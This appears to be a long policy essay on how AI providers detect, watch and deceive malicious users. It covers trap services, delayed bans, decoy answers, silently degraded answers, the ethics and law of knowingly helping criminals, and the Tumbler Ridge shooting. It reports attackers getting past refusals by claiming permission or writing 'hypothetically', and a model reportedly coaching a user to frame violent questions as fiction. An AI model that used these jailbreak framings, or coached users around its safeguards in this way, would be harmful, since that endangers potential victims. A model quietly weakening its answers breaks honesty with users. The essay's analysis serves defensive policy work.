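For hosted models, the technique could help defenders trace an attack to a provider's logs. If a company's trap identified a Claude model, for example, the company could send Anthropic the time of the attack and the text the agent wrote, and Anthropic could search for the account that produced it. If Anthropic still had the records, it might find the attacker's earlier plans and other targets.

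If the trap identifies a private copy of a DeepSeek model, there may be no provider's log to search. Even so, a large network of traps could show whether attackers change models after a provider tightens its refusals, which would help test the second premise. A small live trial has recorded real attacks, including one by DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness the researchers had not tested, but too few so far to show a trend.

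Defenders can't identify a user from the name of a model, since thousands of people may use the same one. The traps also record nothing until an agent attacks them, so they don't capture anyone choosing targets, writing malware or attacking other systems. A fraudster who has a model write an email and then sends it by hand will never encounter a trap.

### What providers tell each other

When a banned user moves to another hosted model, a warning from the first provider could restore much of the visibility defenders lost. The main formal channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told Congress that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

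In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and "threats", which the Forum defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. That definition covers someone who steals an API key, but it does not clearly cover a fraudster who pays for an account and gets help without a jailbreak. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment of AI companies, calls the agreement "narrowly scoped".

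In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared this kind of information and used it to improve their safeguards. It did not say how often they had shared it or describe any cases, so outsiders can't tell whether a ban at one member usually leads to action at another.

There is some evidence that AI companies cooperate on particular problems. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. The companies have a strong commercial reason to cooperate on this, and it's less clear that they would put the same effort into stopping a romance scam.

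The clearest public example of one ban leading to another is still OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the fake posts in Kenya. The companies arranged this between themselves, and neither has published how many such tips it sends or how many lead to a ban. Those two numbers would make it much easier to judge how much defenders lose when users move between hosted models.

Less is known about what governments do with the information. Anthropic seldom names the authorities it informs or describes what they did, so the public can't tell how many of its referrals led to an arrest or a warning to a victim. Authorities may have good reasons to keep an investigation secret, but the secrecy makes it hard to judge what they would lose without the logs.

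The Frontier Model Forum's membership also leaves out many companies that users might turn to after a refusal, including Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, xAI (which makes Grok) and Hugging Face. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers. Until then, the formal channel works best for users who move between large American providers, and those users were already the easiest to follow.

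### What investigators lost when Backpage closed

The best evidence that driving people off a platform can make them harder to find comes from sex-trafficking investigations. On April 6, 2018, US authorities seized Backpage, the largest website for buying and selling sex. Five days later a new law, FOSTA, made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the consequences in *Sex Trafficking* (2021).

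Many website operators moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe. Buyers and sellers spread out over many smaller sites, and no single site replaced Backpage. Buyers and sellers also used social media, dating and messaging services more.

According to a 2019 FBI document that GAO cites, the bureau's ability to identify and locate victims and traffickers fell significantly after the seizure of Backpage. FBI officials explained that police knew the site well and that the company generally responded to legal requests for information. Foreign sites might ignore such requests, and getting evidence through another country's government could take months or years. On social media, encryption, false identities and disappearing messages also hindered investigations.

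After April 2018, prosecutors brought fewer trafficking cases involving Backpage but more involving other websites, so police could still find some of the people who had moved. The total number of cases was falling, but the decline began in 2015, and the Human Trafficking Institute, which supplied the figures, attributes much of it to a broader drop in federal prosecutions. The figures can't show how many traffickers escaped because they moved.

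GAO does not quantify the loss that the FBI described, and it could not separate the law's effects from the seizure's because the two came so close together. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to conclude that the law was of little use to police. The testimony is still worth taking seriously because the officials worked for the same government that had closed the site, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate the damage.

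The seizure of Backpage is an imperfect comparison for refusing malicious AI users because it shut out everyone, as did the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable and Mythos. Sellers of commercial sex also have to advertise, so police can still look for their ads wherever they go. Someone who plans an attack with a private model doesn't need to reveal anything publicly until the attack begins, so the loss of early warning could be worse with AI.

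The movement of adult ads between websites suggests that where users go matters more than whether they leave. When Craigslist removed its adult section in 2010, buyers and sellers shifted to Backpage, where police could still get information on request. After 2018, many of them used sites whose operators were less likely to answer police requests. A refused user who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini is making a move like the first, while one who downloads GLM-5.2 is making a move closer to the second, except that police would have no company to ask for the prompts, even abroad.

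## Delayed bans, decoy answers and traps

If malicious users become harder to follow once they leave, a provider could try to keep some of them where it can see them. It could:

- delay a ban while the model keeps refusing harmful requests
- keep giving the user minor help, such as editing or translation
- give decoy answers, which look helpful but are deliberately useless, weakened or traceable
- set a trap, meaning a service built to attract malicious users and record what they do

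These options differ mainly in how much help the user gets, and someone could support one of them and reject the rest.

Suppose a man asks a model to write a text message and build a web page for a fraud. He plans to pose as a parcel company and text 50,000 people, asking each to pay a small redelivery fee on the page, which will collect their card details.

### Delaying the ban

During a delayed ban, an investigator makes sure the model keeps refusing the man and reads his new conversations as they arrive. The investigator also looks for other accounts that share his payment card or phone number, then closes all of his accounts at once.

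He may reveal more while he tries to get around the refusals. He might paste in a message he wrote himself, containing his page's web address, and ask the model to improve it. The model can refuse that too, but the provider now has the address, which the parcel company could use to get the page taken down.

As long as the model keeps refusing, the open account gives him almost nothing to use against anyone, so delaying the ban adds little risk for potential victims. But he may get past the refusals. Most of the attackers in the Cisco Talos study got past safeguards, often just by claiming to have permission, so a provider would be wise to apply stricter filters to an account it is watching.

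Waiting can also hurt people if the provider holds back a warning. If it learns the page's address on Monday but keeps quiet until Friday to find the man's partners, people who pay on Wednesday lose money that a warning might have saved. The provider could warn the parcel company at once, but if his page then disappeared, the man might guess why. And if he gives up on the model after two refusals, the provider learns no more than it would have from an immediate ban.

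Network defenders have long faced a similar choice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed it in 2012 in revision 2 of its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (replaced in 2025). The guide called delayed containment dangerous because the intruder could gain more access or break into other systems. It accepted watching an intruder only after redirecting them into a sandbox, an isolated system where they can do no damage, and it advised asking lawyers first.

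By that standard, a delayed ban is acceptable only if the refusals work as well as a sandbox. A provider also has less incentive than a hacked company to end the delay quickly, because the parcel fraudster endangers people who have no connection with the provider, whereas an intruder on a company's network mostly endangers that company.

Providers have disclosed little about how long they wait before banning accounts. Anthropic says its investigators detect suspicious activity, study it, identify who is responsible where they can, and then ban the accounts, which implies some delay.

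The closest public example is the chikungunya case. Anthropic's filter blocked the grant application in May 2026, and Anthropic banned the accounts when its investigation ended later that month, so the accounts stayed open for less than a month after the block. Anthropic does not say whether Claude kept answering the other scientists on the platform during that time. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, by contrast, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them.

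Anthropic seems more willing to wait when companies try to copy its models. It says it tries to trace the proxy accounts to an organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning them one at a time. The biggest copying campaign, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these took place after it had noticed the accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much copying this approach allowed.

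Under its published rules for developers, OpenAI instead tells customers why it has restricted them. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic looks suspicious enough can lose access to some models while OpenAI reviews the activity, and receives an error code that gives the reason. If the customer has labelled its own users individually, OpenAI may suspend just one of them, after human review and warnings. The warnings are fair to honest security researchers, whom OpenAI admits it sometimes flags, but a malicious user who received one would know they were being monitored.

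OpenAI also has a milder measure for accounts that send many risky requests about hacking or biology. It can temporarily run extra automated checks on every request they send, according to its help page for GPT-5.6. The account stays open under stricter filters, much as in a well-run delayed ban. However, OpenAI notifies the user of the checks and uses them to stop harmful answers, not to learn about the user.

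Neither company has published a policy of leaving malicious accounts open in order to learn more, or figures on how long such accounts stay open.

### Giving minor help

A user who gets nothing but refusals has little reason to come back. The user behind the plan against Sanae Takaichi may have come back because the model edited reports. If the model gave the parcel fraudster similar help, he might ask it to tidy up a weekly summary for his partners. Besides the plan, the provider could then learn the partners' names and the results of the fraud, including how many people had paid and which banks had stopped the payments.

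To do this deliberately, an investigator would need a list of permitted tasks for the account, based on how each task affects the victims. Writing that list is harder than it sounds because similar tasks can have different effects. Correcting the grammar of a report for the fraudster's partners does little to the victims, but correcting the grammar of the text message makes the fraud more convincing. A table showing which version of the message brought in the most money looks like clerical work, but it would help the fraudster improve the next batch.

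A fraud case in Anthropic's September report shows how much harm this could do. The operators ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users, who paid for messages with in-app coins. About three-quarters of the profiles users saw were Claude playing invented people, and the rest belonged to paid workers who handled video calls and other things Claude couldn't do. Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the charges. Some users told Claude they were seriously ill or in acute distress.

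Any one of those messages would have passed as minor help. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, it did not let the scheme run in order to study it. If it had done so for one more week, Claude would have sent another 1.2 million messages, at that rate, to people who thought they might be talking to a partner.

Providers do give suspicious users less help in another way, by passing their requests to a weaker model. Users of Claude's apps see which model answered, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen the weaker model as a fallback.

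OpenAI seems to have been less open at first. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quoted what appears to be a company notice about requests that had triggered its hacking checks. According to the notice, OpenAI planned to start notifying users when it rerouted their requests, which suggests that some of them did not know. By April, the system displayed a message when it sent a request to the older GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on a developer's website. With GPT-5.6, the user decides whether to retry on a weaker model, and OpenAI says that its coding tool Codex "will not silently switch models through this control".

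Neither company presents rerouting as a way to keep observing malicious users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the weaker model can't help a malicious user as much, and Anthropic accepts that some legitimate users will get worse answers. Being rerouted is also weak evidence that a user is malicious. An Anthropic help page calls the company's blocking safeguards "intentionally broad" and says they also check files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger them.

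Rerouting users to a weaker model limits harm in hacking and biology because the best models are much better at them. It wouldn't hinder the parcel fraudster, because even a small model can write a convincing text about a missed delivery.

### What a decoy answer has to do

A decoy answer is meant to keep the user's trust without helping him. For the parcel fraud, the provider could try several kinds:

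- A useless message, full of mistakes or naming a company that doesn't operate in the country. The man would probably notice before sending it.
- A weakened message, which reads well but lacks the urgency that makes people pay. He might not notice for days, but some of the 50,000 recipients would still pay.
- A traceable message, with an unusual phrase that phone companies have agreed to block. This seems the most promising, but he might reword the phrase, or one phone company might be slow to block it.

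If the traceable message gets through, the provider has written a working fraud message and an investigator has approved it.

A good decoy answer has to convince someone who may know the subject better than the provider's staff, without helping that person or anyone they pass it to. It also must not harm a user whom the provider has wrongly judged to be malicious. These requirements conflict because an expert will believe an answer only if most of it is right, and the correct parts are useful.

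Designers of honeypots have struggled with a similar conflict for decades. Bridges and colleagues explain that simple decoy systems are safe to run, but experts doubt they will ever convince a skilled human attacker. Realistic decoys are generally real computers, which cost more and carry more risk. An AI provider would face the same trade-off with every decoy answer. Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys.

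How long the deception lasts depends on how quickly the user can test the answer. A hacker who runs a useless script sees it fail within seconds and asks for a corrected one. The parcel fraudster has to wait a few days to see who pays. A biologist might need weeks to find out that a laboratory procedure doesn't work, so a decoy could cause the longest delay in that case. But a false procedure could injure someone in the laboratory or lead an honest scientist to mishandle a dangerous organism.

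Bridges and colleagues mention chatbots that researchers built to waste email and phone scammers' time by keeping them talking. These decoys are easier to make than decoy answers from an AI provider would be, because a chatbot playing a victim only has to supply conversation, while a provider playing an accomplice would have to hand over something that looked like finished work.

### The innocent user

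A trainer at a bank might ask for the same scam text message as a fraudster to test whether employees would fall for it. If the model refuses, she can complain, explain herself or write the message on her own. If it secretly gives her a weak version, most employees will pass the test and the bank will wrongly conclude that they can spot a scam.

Providers sometimes ban people by mistake. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 and 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 succeeded. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. If the same share of those bans were reversed on appeal, there would be about 15,500 reversals.

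This is a very rough guide to how often a provider would give decoys to the wrong people. Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons besides fraud and hacking, and a provider would presumably use decoys on far fewer users, after a closer look. But many people who are wrongly banned never appeal. More importantly, banned users know they have been banned. The bank trainer would think the decoy was an ordinary answer and would not appeal, so the provider would seldom find out about its mistakes.

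### The silent safeguard in Fable 5

No provider has disclosed giving false answers to suspected criminals. The closest disclosed practice concerned people developing AI models and lasted only a few days.

The system card for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, described a safeguard against using the model for frontier AI development, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Willison (2026), quotes the original wording. Fable would answer these requests less well without telling the user, rather than refuse them or pass them to another model. Anthropic could do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or applying a small amount of extra training. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

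Many AI researchers were angry. Critics thought a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't (Fortune, 2026). The next day, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Fable would pass these requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as it already did for requests about hacking and biology.

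*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which contains a real argument for hidden measures. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic said this had let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. The same reasoning would apply to the parcel fraudster, who can learn nothing from a restriction he doesn't know about.

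The reaction shows how a secret policy towards a few users can affect everyone else. Once users know that a provider sometimes weakens its answers on purpose, any of them may wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. The reaction doesn't show that people would object to misleading a fraudster, since the users in this case were mostly engineers who were at worst breaking Anthropic's terms of service.

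A provider that used decoys would have good reason to keep them secret, so the lack of disclosures is weak evidence that no provider does. One example became public in March 2026, when Anthropic mistakenly published part of the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, as Fortune (2026) reported. The code included an optional setting that made Anthropic's servers quietly add descriptions of non-existent tools to the instructions Claude received. With the setting on, anyone who recorded Claude's traffic to train a rival model would be training it partly on false data. The number of users affected, if any, is not public.

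Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google has real-time defences against copying that "can degrade student model performance". A student model is one that learns from another model's answers. In describing these defences, Google does not explain what they change in the answers or whether it tells the user.

Decoys are much easier to use against copying than against fraud. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Honest users can still read the summary and get the same answer, so wrongly suspecting them does little harm. Nothing comparable would work on the parcel fraudster, because he wants the answer itself.

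### Running a service for criminals

A provider could also set a trap by offering a model under another name, advertising it on criminal forums as free of restrictions, and recording everything its customers do. The parcel fraudster might well subscribe. He would speak openly because he would think nobody minded, and the provider would also learn about hundreds of other customers.

Unlike the researchers' decoy AI servers, a trap that kept its customers would need a real model that wrote good fraud messages. It would therefore help everyone who signed up, including novices who would otherwise have given up. If a customer emptied a pensioner's bank account, the provider would have supplied the message and charged for it. The trap would fail if its customers asked for help without revealing who they were.

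No AI provider has disclosed running a service like this. But police have run other kinds of criminal services, and two of those operations produced a great deal of evidence.

On June 20, 2017, Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, a large online drug market, with judicial authorisation, and ran it for about a month. They altered the site to record users' passwords and save readable copies of messages before encrypting them. In early July, an American-led operation took down AlphaBay, a bigger market, and many of its users looked for a replacement. According to Europol, the European Union's police agency, the number of new Hansa members rose eightfold.

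Dutch police closed Hansa on July 20 and passed about 10,000 foreign buyers' addresses to Europol. They later told Wired that they had gathered at least some information on 420,000 users. But about 27,000 sales went through while they ran the market, because they banned fentanyl, a very dangerous opioid, but let most other trade continue.

The FBI's operation lasted much longer. In 2018 American authorities shut down Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. A former distributor of its phones was developing a new one, called ANOM, and offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian police arranged for the phones to send them a copy of every message, and dealers whom criminals trusted sold them. When the police closed a competitor, Sky Global, in March 2021, the number of active ANOM users roughly tripled.

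The FBI disclosed the operation on June 8, 2021. By then, according to the US Justice Department, ANOM had supplied more than 12,000 phones to over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries. Police had collected 27 million messages, arrested more than 800 people and seized over eight tons of cocaine.

### What a provider lacks

In both operations, police shut one service and monitored another, so the criminals who fled to the second were watched more closely than before. The opposite happened after Backpage closed. The two operations are the best precedent for the idea that defenders can choose where malicious users go. AI providers can't easily copy them, because police could switch off the servers that AlphaBay and Sky Global ran on, but nobody can switch off the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

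Hansa's users also had to give an address for drug deliveries, and ANOM's users discussed shipments that police could intercept. The parcel fraudster, however, doesn't need to tell a chatbot where he lives, and he can pay for it with a stolen card. The provider might have a detailed record of his methods without knowing who he is.

Police could also act on what they learned by getting a court order, searching a house, seizing a shipment or arresting someone before a killing. If a provider learns that a customer of its trap is about to rob someone, it can cut him off, warn the victim if it knows who that is, and tell the police, who may be in another country or busy with other things. A police force running the trap itself with a provider's help would have the powers a provider lacks, but it would still have to decide how good the model's answers should be.

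An AI trap would also provide some of the skill a crime requires, which Hansa and ANOM did not. Dutch police provided a place to trade on Hansa, and the FBI provided ANOM phones, but the dealers already had the drugs and knew how to sell them. Those operations did some harm, because people took the drugs sold through them, but most of the dealers could probably have used another market or another phone. A fraudster who can't write a convincing message in English might not have been able to commit the fraud without the model.

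Even a successful trap could reduce visibility once it became public. The FBI wanted criminals to lose confidence in encrypted phones, which would leave them with fewer safe ways to communicate. But if criminals lost confidence in hosted AI models, they could run private ones, and providers would catch fewer of them through the logs they already keep.

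## Moral and legal limits on knowingly helping

A provider that gives a malicious user working answers, hoping to catch more people later, takes part in the crime it is investigating. Whether this is morally or legally permissible depends on exactly what the provider contributes.

### Failing to stop, watching and helping

If a classifier flags a request from a man preparing to lock a hospital's computers for ransom, and nobody reads the flag, the provider has failed to stop an attack. How much blame it deserves depends on how easily it could have noticed. Missing one flag among millions is forgivable, but a provider that never hired anyone to read its flags has less of an excuse.

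Now suppose an investigator reads the flag and delays the ban to find out which hospital the man has in mind, while the model keeps refusing to help. The provider now knows about the plan, so staying silent is a choice, and the investigator has to justify every day without a warning. But the provider still contributes nothing to the attack.

The investigator could also let the model answer. If the man's ransomware crashes on the hospital's older machines and the model repairs it, the provider has built part of the attack. Although the provider meant well, that repair may now harm patients.

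Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so they see a large moral difference between watching the man and repairing his software. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, believe the difference matters only if it changes what happens to the patients.

### The argument for helping, and its critics

The consequentialist case for helping is strongest when the help is easy to get elsewhere. Suppose the parcel fraudster wants his text message translated into Portuguese. A free translation tool could do it, so a refusal may protect nobody. If the model translates the message, he may come back the next day and reveal his partners' names or the address of his web page. The same people receive the message either way, but defenders who have those details can prepare for it.

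This argument assumes that the fraudster would have carried on without the model and that the information will prevent more harm than the help causes. It is easy to overestimate how often the first assumption holds, since research on burglary and other crimes found that offenders often don't turn to another opportunity when one closes.

Critics object that a provider who knowingly helps malicious users becomes complicit. Someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong shares responsibility for it, even if the contribution was small and somebody else would have made it. For example, a getaway driver is still responsible for his part in a robbery if the robbers could have found another driver.

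A consequentialist can fairly answer that the motives differ, since the driver wants the robbery to succeed and the provider wants the fraud to fail. Few people think an undercover officer who buys heroin to arrest a dealer is the dealer's accomplice. But the officer's purchase takes heroin off the market, whereas a provider that translates a scam message gives the scammer a new message to send.

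The people who receive the fraudster's message haven't agreed to this. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives and offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. The captives beg Jim to accept. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he also thought utilitarians reached this answer too easily. The provider is in a worse position than Jim in one respect, because it can't ask the fraudster's targets for their consent without revealing the operation.

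A supporter of helping might reply that people would agree in advance to a policy that lowered everyone's risk of fraud. This argument is stronger when the same people bear the risk and get the benefit. A pensioner who loses her savings this week gains little from an arrest next month. The provider could refund her, which would also give it a reason to end the operation quickly, but a refund isn't a remedy when a victim dies.

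Someone who accepts such trade-offs may still doubt that a company should make them. Police answer to courts and elected governments, at least in principle, while a company's investigators answer to its managers, who may want an impressive case for the next threat report. The usual reply is that police often can't or won't act, especially against foreign spies, and that the provider may be the only one who can see the attack coming. But this is a better argument for telling the target than for helping the attacker, because a ministry that knows it is under attack can decide whether to let investigators keep watching.

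Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, could also support a flat rule against helping, on the grounds that people who decide case by case will help too often. The harm from helping comes early and the benefit comes later, if at all, yet an investigator who wants one more name can always find a reason to wait another week.

### Three requests

The scam translation is the easiest of the three cases to defend, because the help is widely available, the losses are financial, and the provider could repay them. If the phone companies have already agreed to block the message, the expected harm is small. Without that agreement, the provider is risking strangers' money.

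In the second case, a user pastes in a program that steals passwords and asks why it crashes. A repair could turn a failed attack into a successful one, particularly if the user isn't skilled enough to find the fault. Helping would also give the provider less new information than it might seem, because the request already included the program. The provider can pass a copy to security companies, which can update their products to recognise it. Repairing the program would mainly give the provider a chance of seeing another request, and the repaired version might be harder to detect. Complicity and consequences both count against helping here, unless the fault is so simple that any other tool would find it.

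In the third case, someone has most of a method for turning a virus into a weapon and asks for the step that doesn't work. The provider can justify refusing without a theory of complicity, because so many people could die that even a small chance of supplying the missing step outweighs almost anything it might learn. The user can also pass the answer on, and a later arrest would not undo that. The provider should refuse and contact the authorities, who can search a laboratory. Giving a decoy answer would not be safe either, because false laboratory instructions can also injure people.

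### Operation Fast and Furious

American federal agents tried a similar strategy with guns. In late 2009, the Phoenix office of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) was investigating a ring of straw buyers, who buy guns in their own names for somebody else. The ring's guns were going to Mexican drug cartels. Arresting one buyer would have achieved little, because the ring could recruit another. The agents and federal prosecutors wanted to catch the leaders, so they let the buying continue.

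The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of ATF's Operation Fast and Furious and Related Matters* (2012) is the official account of what went wrong. Suspects bought about 2,000 guns for roughly $1.5 million, and agents seized only about 100 during the investigation. ATF lost track of most of the weapons and made few arrests, according to East Idaho News' *‘Fast and Furious’ Probe Clears Holder, Faults ATF and Justice Department*. Police later recovered some of the guns at crime scenes in Mexico and the United States.

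In December 2010, the Border Patrol agent Brian Terry died in a gunfight in Arizona. Two rifles found at the scene came from a straw buyer who had purchased them eleven months earlier, when ATF already suspected him. Tests could not establish whether either had fired the fatal shot. Prosecutors charged the buyer and 19 others in January 2011.

The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, told Congress that the report described "a pattern of serious failures" (Horowitz, 2012, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*). According to a passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Showstopper*, officials in this operation and an earlier one knowingly failed to intercept guns "without adequately taking into account the danger to public safety". Horowitz's office recommended 14 officials for possible discipline.

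ATF kept the operation going for the same reason a defender would keep a malicious account open. Each new purchase might have led to the leaders, and each arrest would have ended that chance. A supporter of helping could say that the idea was reasonable and ATF carried it out badly, since agents might have followed the guns more closely or stopped after the first hundred. But the same reason to continue would still have applied after the first hundred. The people most likely to be shot were in Mexico, and nobody had asked them or told their government.

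Much of the visibility also came too late. ATF had the guns' serial numbers, so it could learn where a gun had gone when police recovered it, often after a crime. A provider has the same problem with malware because it seldom learns where users deploy their tools.

The operation also suggests that public authority does not solve the problem. ATF was a government agency working with prosecutors. Its wiretap applications contained details that should have made a careful reader question the tactics, but senior officials did not read the applications. Public authority did provide accountability afterwards, through an inspector general who could question officials and a congressional committee that could hold hearings. An AI company that ran a similar operation might never have to publish the results.

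The comparison with Fast and Furious isn't exact. Gun shops made the sales while ATF watched, and some shops were cooperating with the agents. An AI provider would both supply the help and monitor the user, so its involvement would be more direct. But a provider can close an account whenever its terms allow, while prosecutors in Phoenix worried about whether they had legal grounds to seize guns. A translated text message is also much less dangerous than a rifle, so the operation is better evidence about repairing malware than about translating scams.

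### Aiding and abetting

Under US law, a company doesn't usually become an accomplice just by knowing that criminals use its service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it.

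The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had given Islamic State the same service they gave everyone else, and the relatives could not connect that service closely enough to the attack. The Court also found no general duty to cut off customers who use an ordinary service for crime.

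A provider that overlooks a malicious user is in much the same position as Twitter. A provider that watches a user while its model refuses to help him is probably in that position too. But if an investigator approves a working scam message, the provider knows about a particular crime and has chosen to contribute to it. The Court left open the possibility that a business could be liable if it provides its services in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous to a terrorist group.

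*Taamneh* was a civil case about terrorism. To convict someone of aiding a federal crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person meant to help it happen, so a provider could argue that it wanted the crime to fail. That defence worked in *Wilson v. People*, a 1939 Colorado case. Wilson helped an acquaintance climb into a drugstore, then telephoned the police while the man was still inside because he wanted him caught. The state's Supreme Court overturned Wilson's conviction. But Wilson called within minutes, and a court would have to excuse much more if a provider waited three weeks to learn the names of a fraudster's partners.

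English law puts more weight on knowledge. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator told a driver that his lorry was overloaded but gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the offence, although the Board had nothing to gain from the offence. A separate offence of assisting crime, created in 2007, has a defence for people who acted reasonably. In assessing that defence, courts consider the person's purpose and any authority they claim to have had.

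A good motive is least likely to protect a provider legally when the user is most dangerous. US law makes it a crime to knowingly provide services to a designated terrorist organisation, even without intending to further terrorism. It is also a crime to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation develop a biological weapon.

All these rules treat a company more harshly for the same help if it knows more. A provider that investigates its users carefully therefore takes a legal risk if it keeps helping them. It can avoid most of that risk by refusing once it knows what they are doing.

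### Why police may do what a company may not

Some countries conditionally allow police to break the law in an investigation. In Canada, designated officers may commit acts that would otherwise be crimes if the acts are reasonable and proportionate. Under the Criminal Code, they may never cause death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence. They can also direct a civilian to act, so a Canadian provider might be able to help a suspect lawfully on an officer's instructions. In the United Kingdom, a 2021 law lets certain public bodies authorise their covert sources to commit crimes, but they must notify an independent judicial commissioner of the authorisation.

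A provider running its own trap would lack the judicial authorisation that Dutch police had for Hansa, and it can't grant itself that permission, however careful its internal review. Authorisation wouldn't settle the moral question, as Fast and Furious shows, but it would require someone outside the company to approve the plan.

Working with police brings a provider legal restrictions as well as powers. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, explains that courts can treat a company's search as the government's if officials encouraged or participated in it enough. The amendment usually doesn't apply when a provider reads its own logs under its own policy. But if the FBI asks the provider to keep an account open and report what the user types, prosecutors may need to show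 that they had a warrant.

Police also have to avoid entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent 26 months sending a Nebraska farmer letters and fake surveys before he ordered illegal pornography from them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown he was inclined to commit the crime before the agents contacted him. In Canada, police may offer someone the opportunity to commit a crime only if they reasonably suspect that person or are conducting a genuine inquiry, and a judge can halt the prosecution if they go further.

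Merely answering a fraudster's request is unlikely to be entrapment, since he thought of the fraud himself. The risk would be greater if a model working for the police suggested better targets or talked a hesitant user into continuing, and models tend to make suggestions. If the provider is acting entirely on its own, a US defendant generally can't use the entrapment defence.

An operation can pass every entrapment test and still wrong the people the suspect robs, because entrapment law protects only the suspect.

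### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Someone who opposes knowingly helping malicious users may still think a provider should warn people about what it sees. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The dead included an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and another 27 were wounded, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

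Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision to Canada's AI minister in a letter dated February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and staff had reviewed it to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. They banned it in June 2025 but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that a group of employees debated contacting the police before company leaders decided against it.

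Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public.

What ChatGPT told her is less certain. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were extracts from her conversations, but did not disclose its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI had closed her first account because she asked about mass killings at a famous real mall. On the second, ChatGPT reportedly told her, "Don't use real-world locations," and suggested presenting her questions as fiction. By the magazine's account, after she added the word "hypothetically", it described how a shotgun would perform in a crowded classroom. OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press's requests for comment. The company has since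 fought an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, and Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that it lost an attempt to keep her conversations private.

OpenAI had visibility in June 2025. A classifier had found the account, and people had read the conversations and were worried enough to argue about them. Keeping the account open would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to tell somebody what it learned. If the reports about the second account are right, the ban then left OpenAI in the worst position, because its model was helping her while nobody was watching.

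OpenAI has since loosened its referral rules. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI considers a referral, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

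Some of this work was apparently under way before the shooting. In a letter 16 days afterwards, O'Leary dated the consultation with experts to "several months ago". OpenAI has not said whether it applied the stricter rules to accounts it had already banned. If it had done so in late 2025, it might have given Van Rootselaar's name to the police in time.

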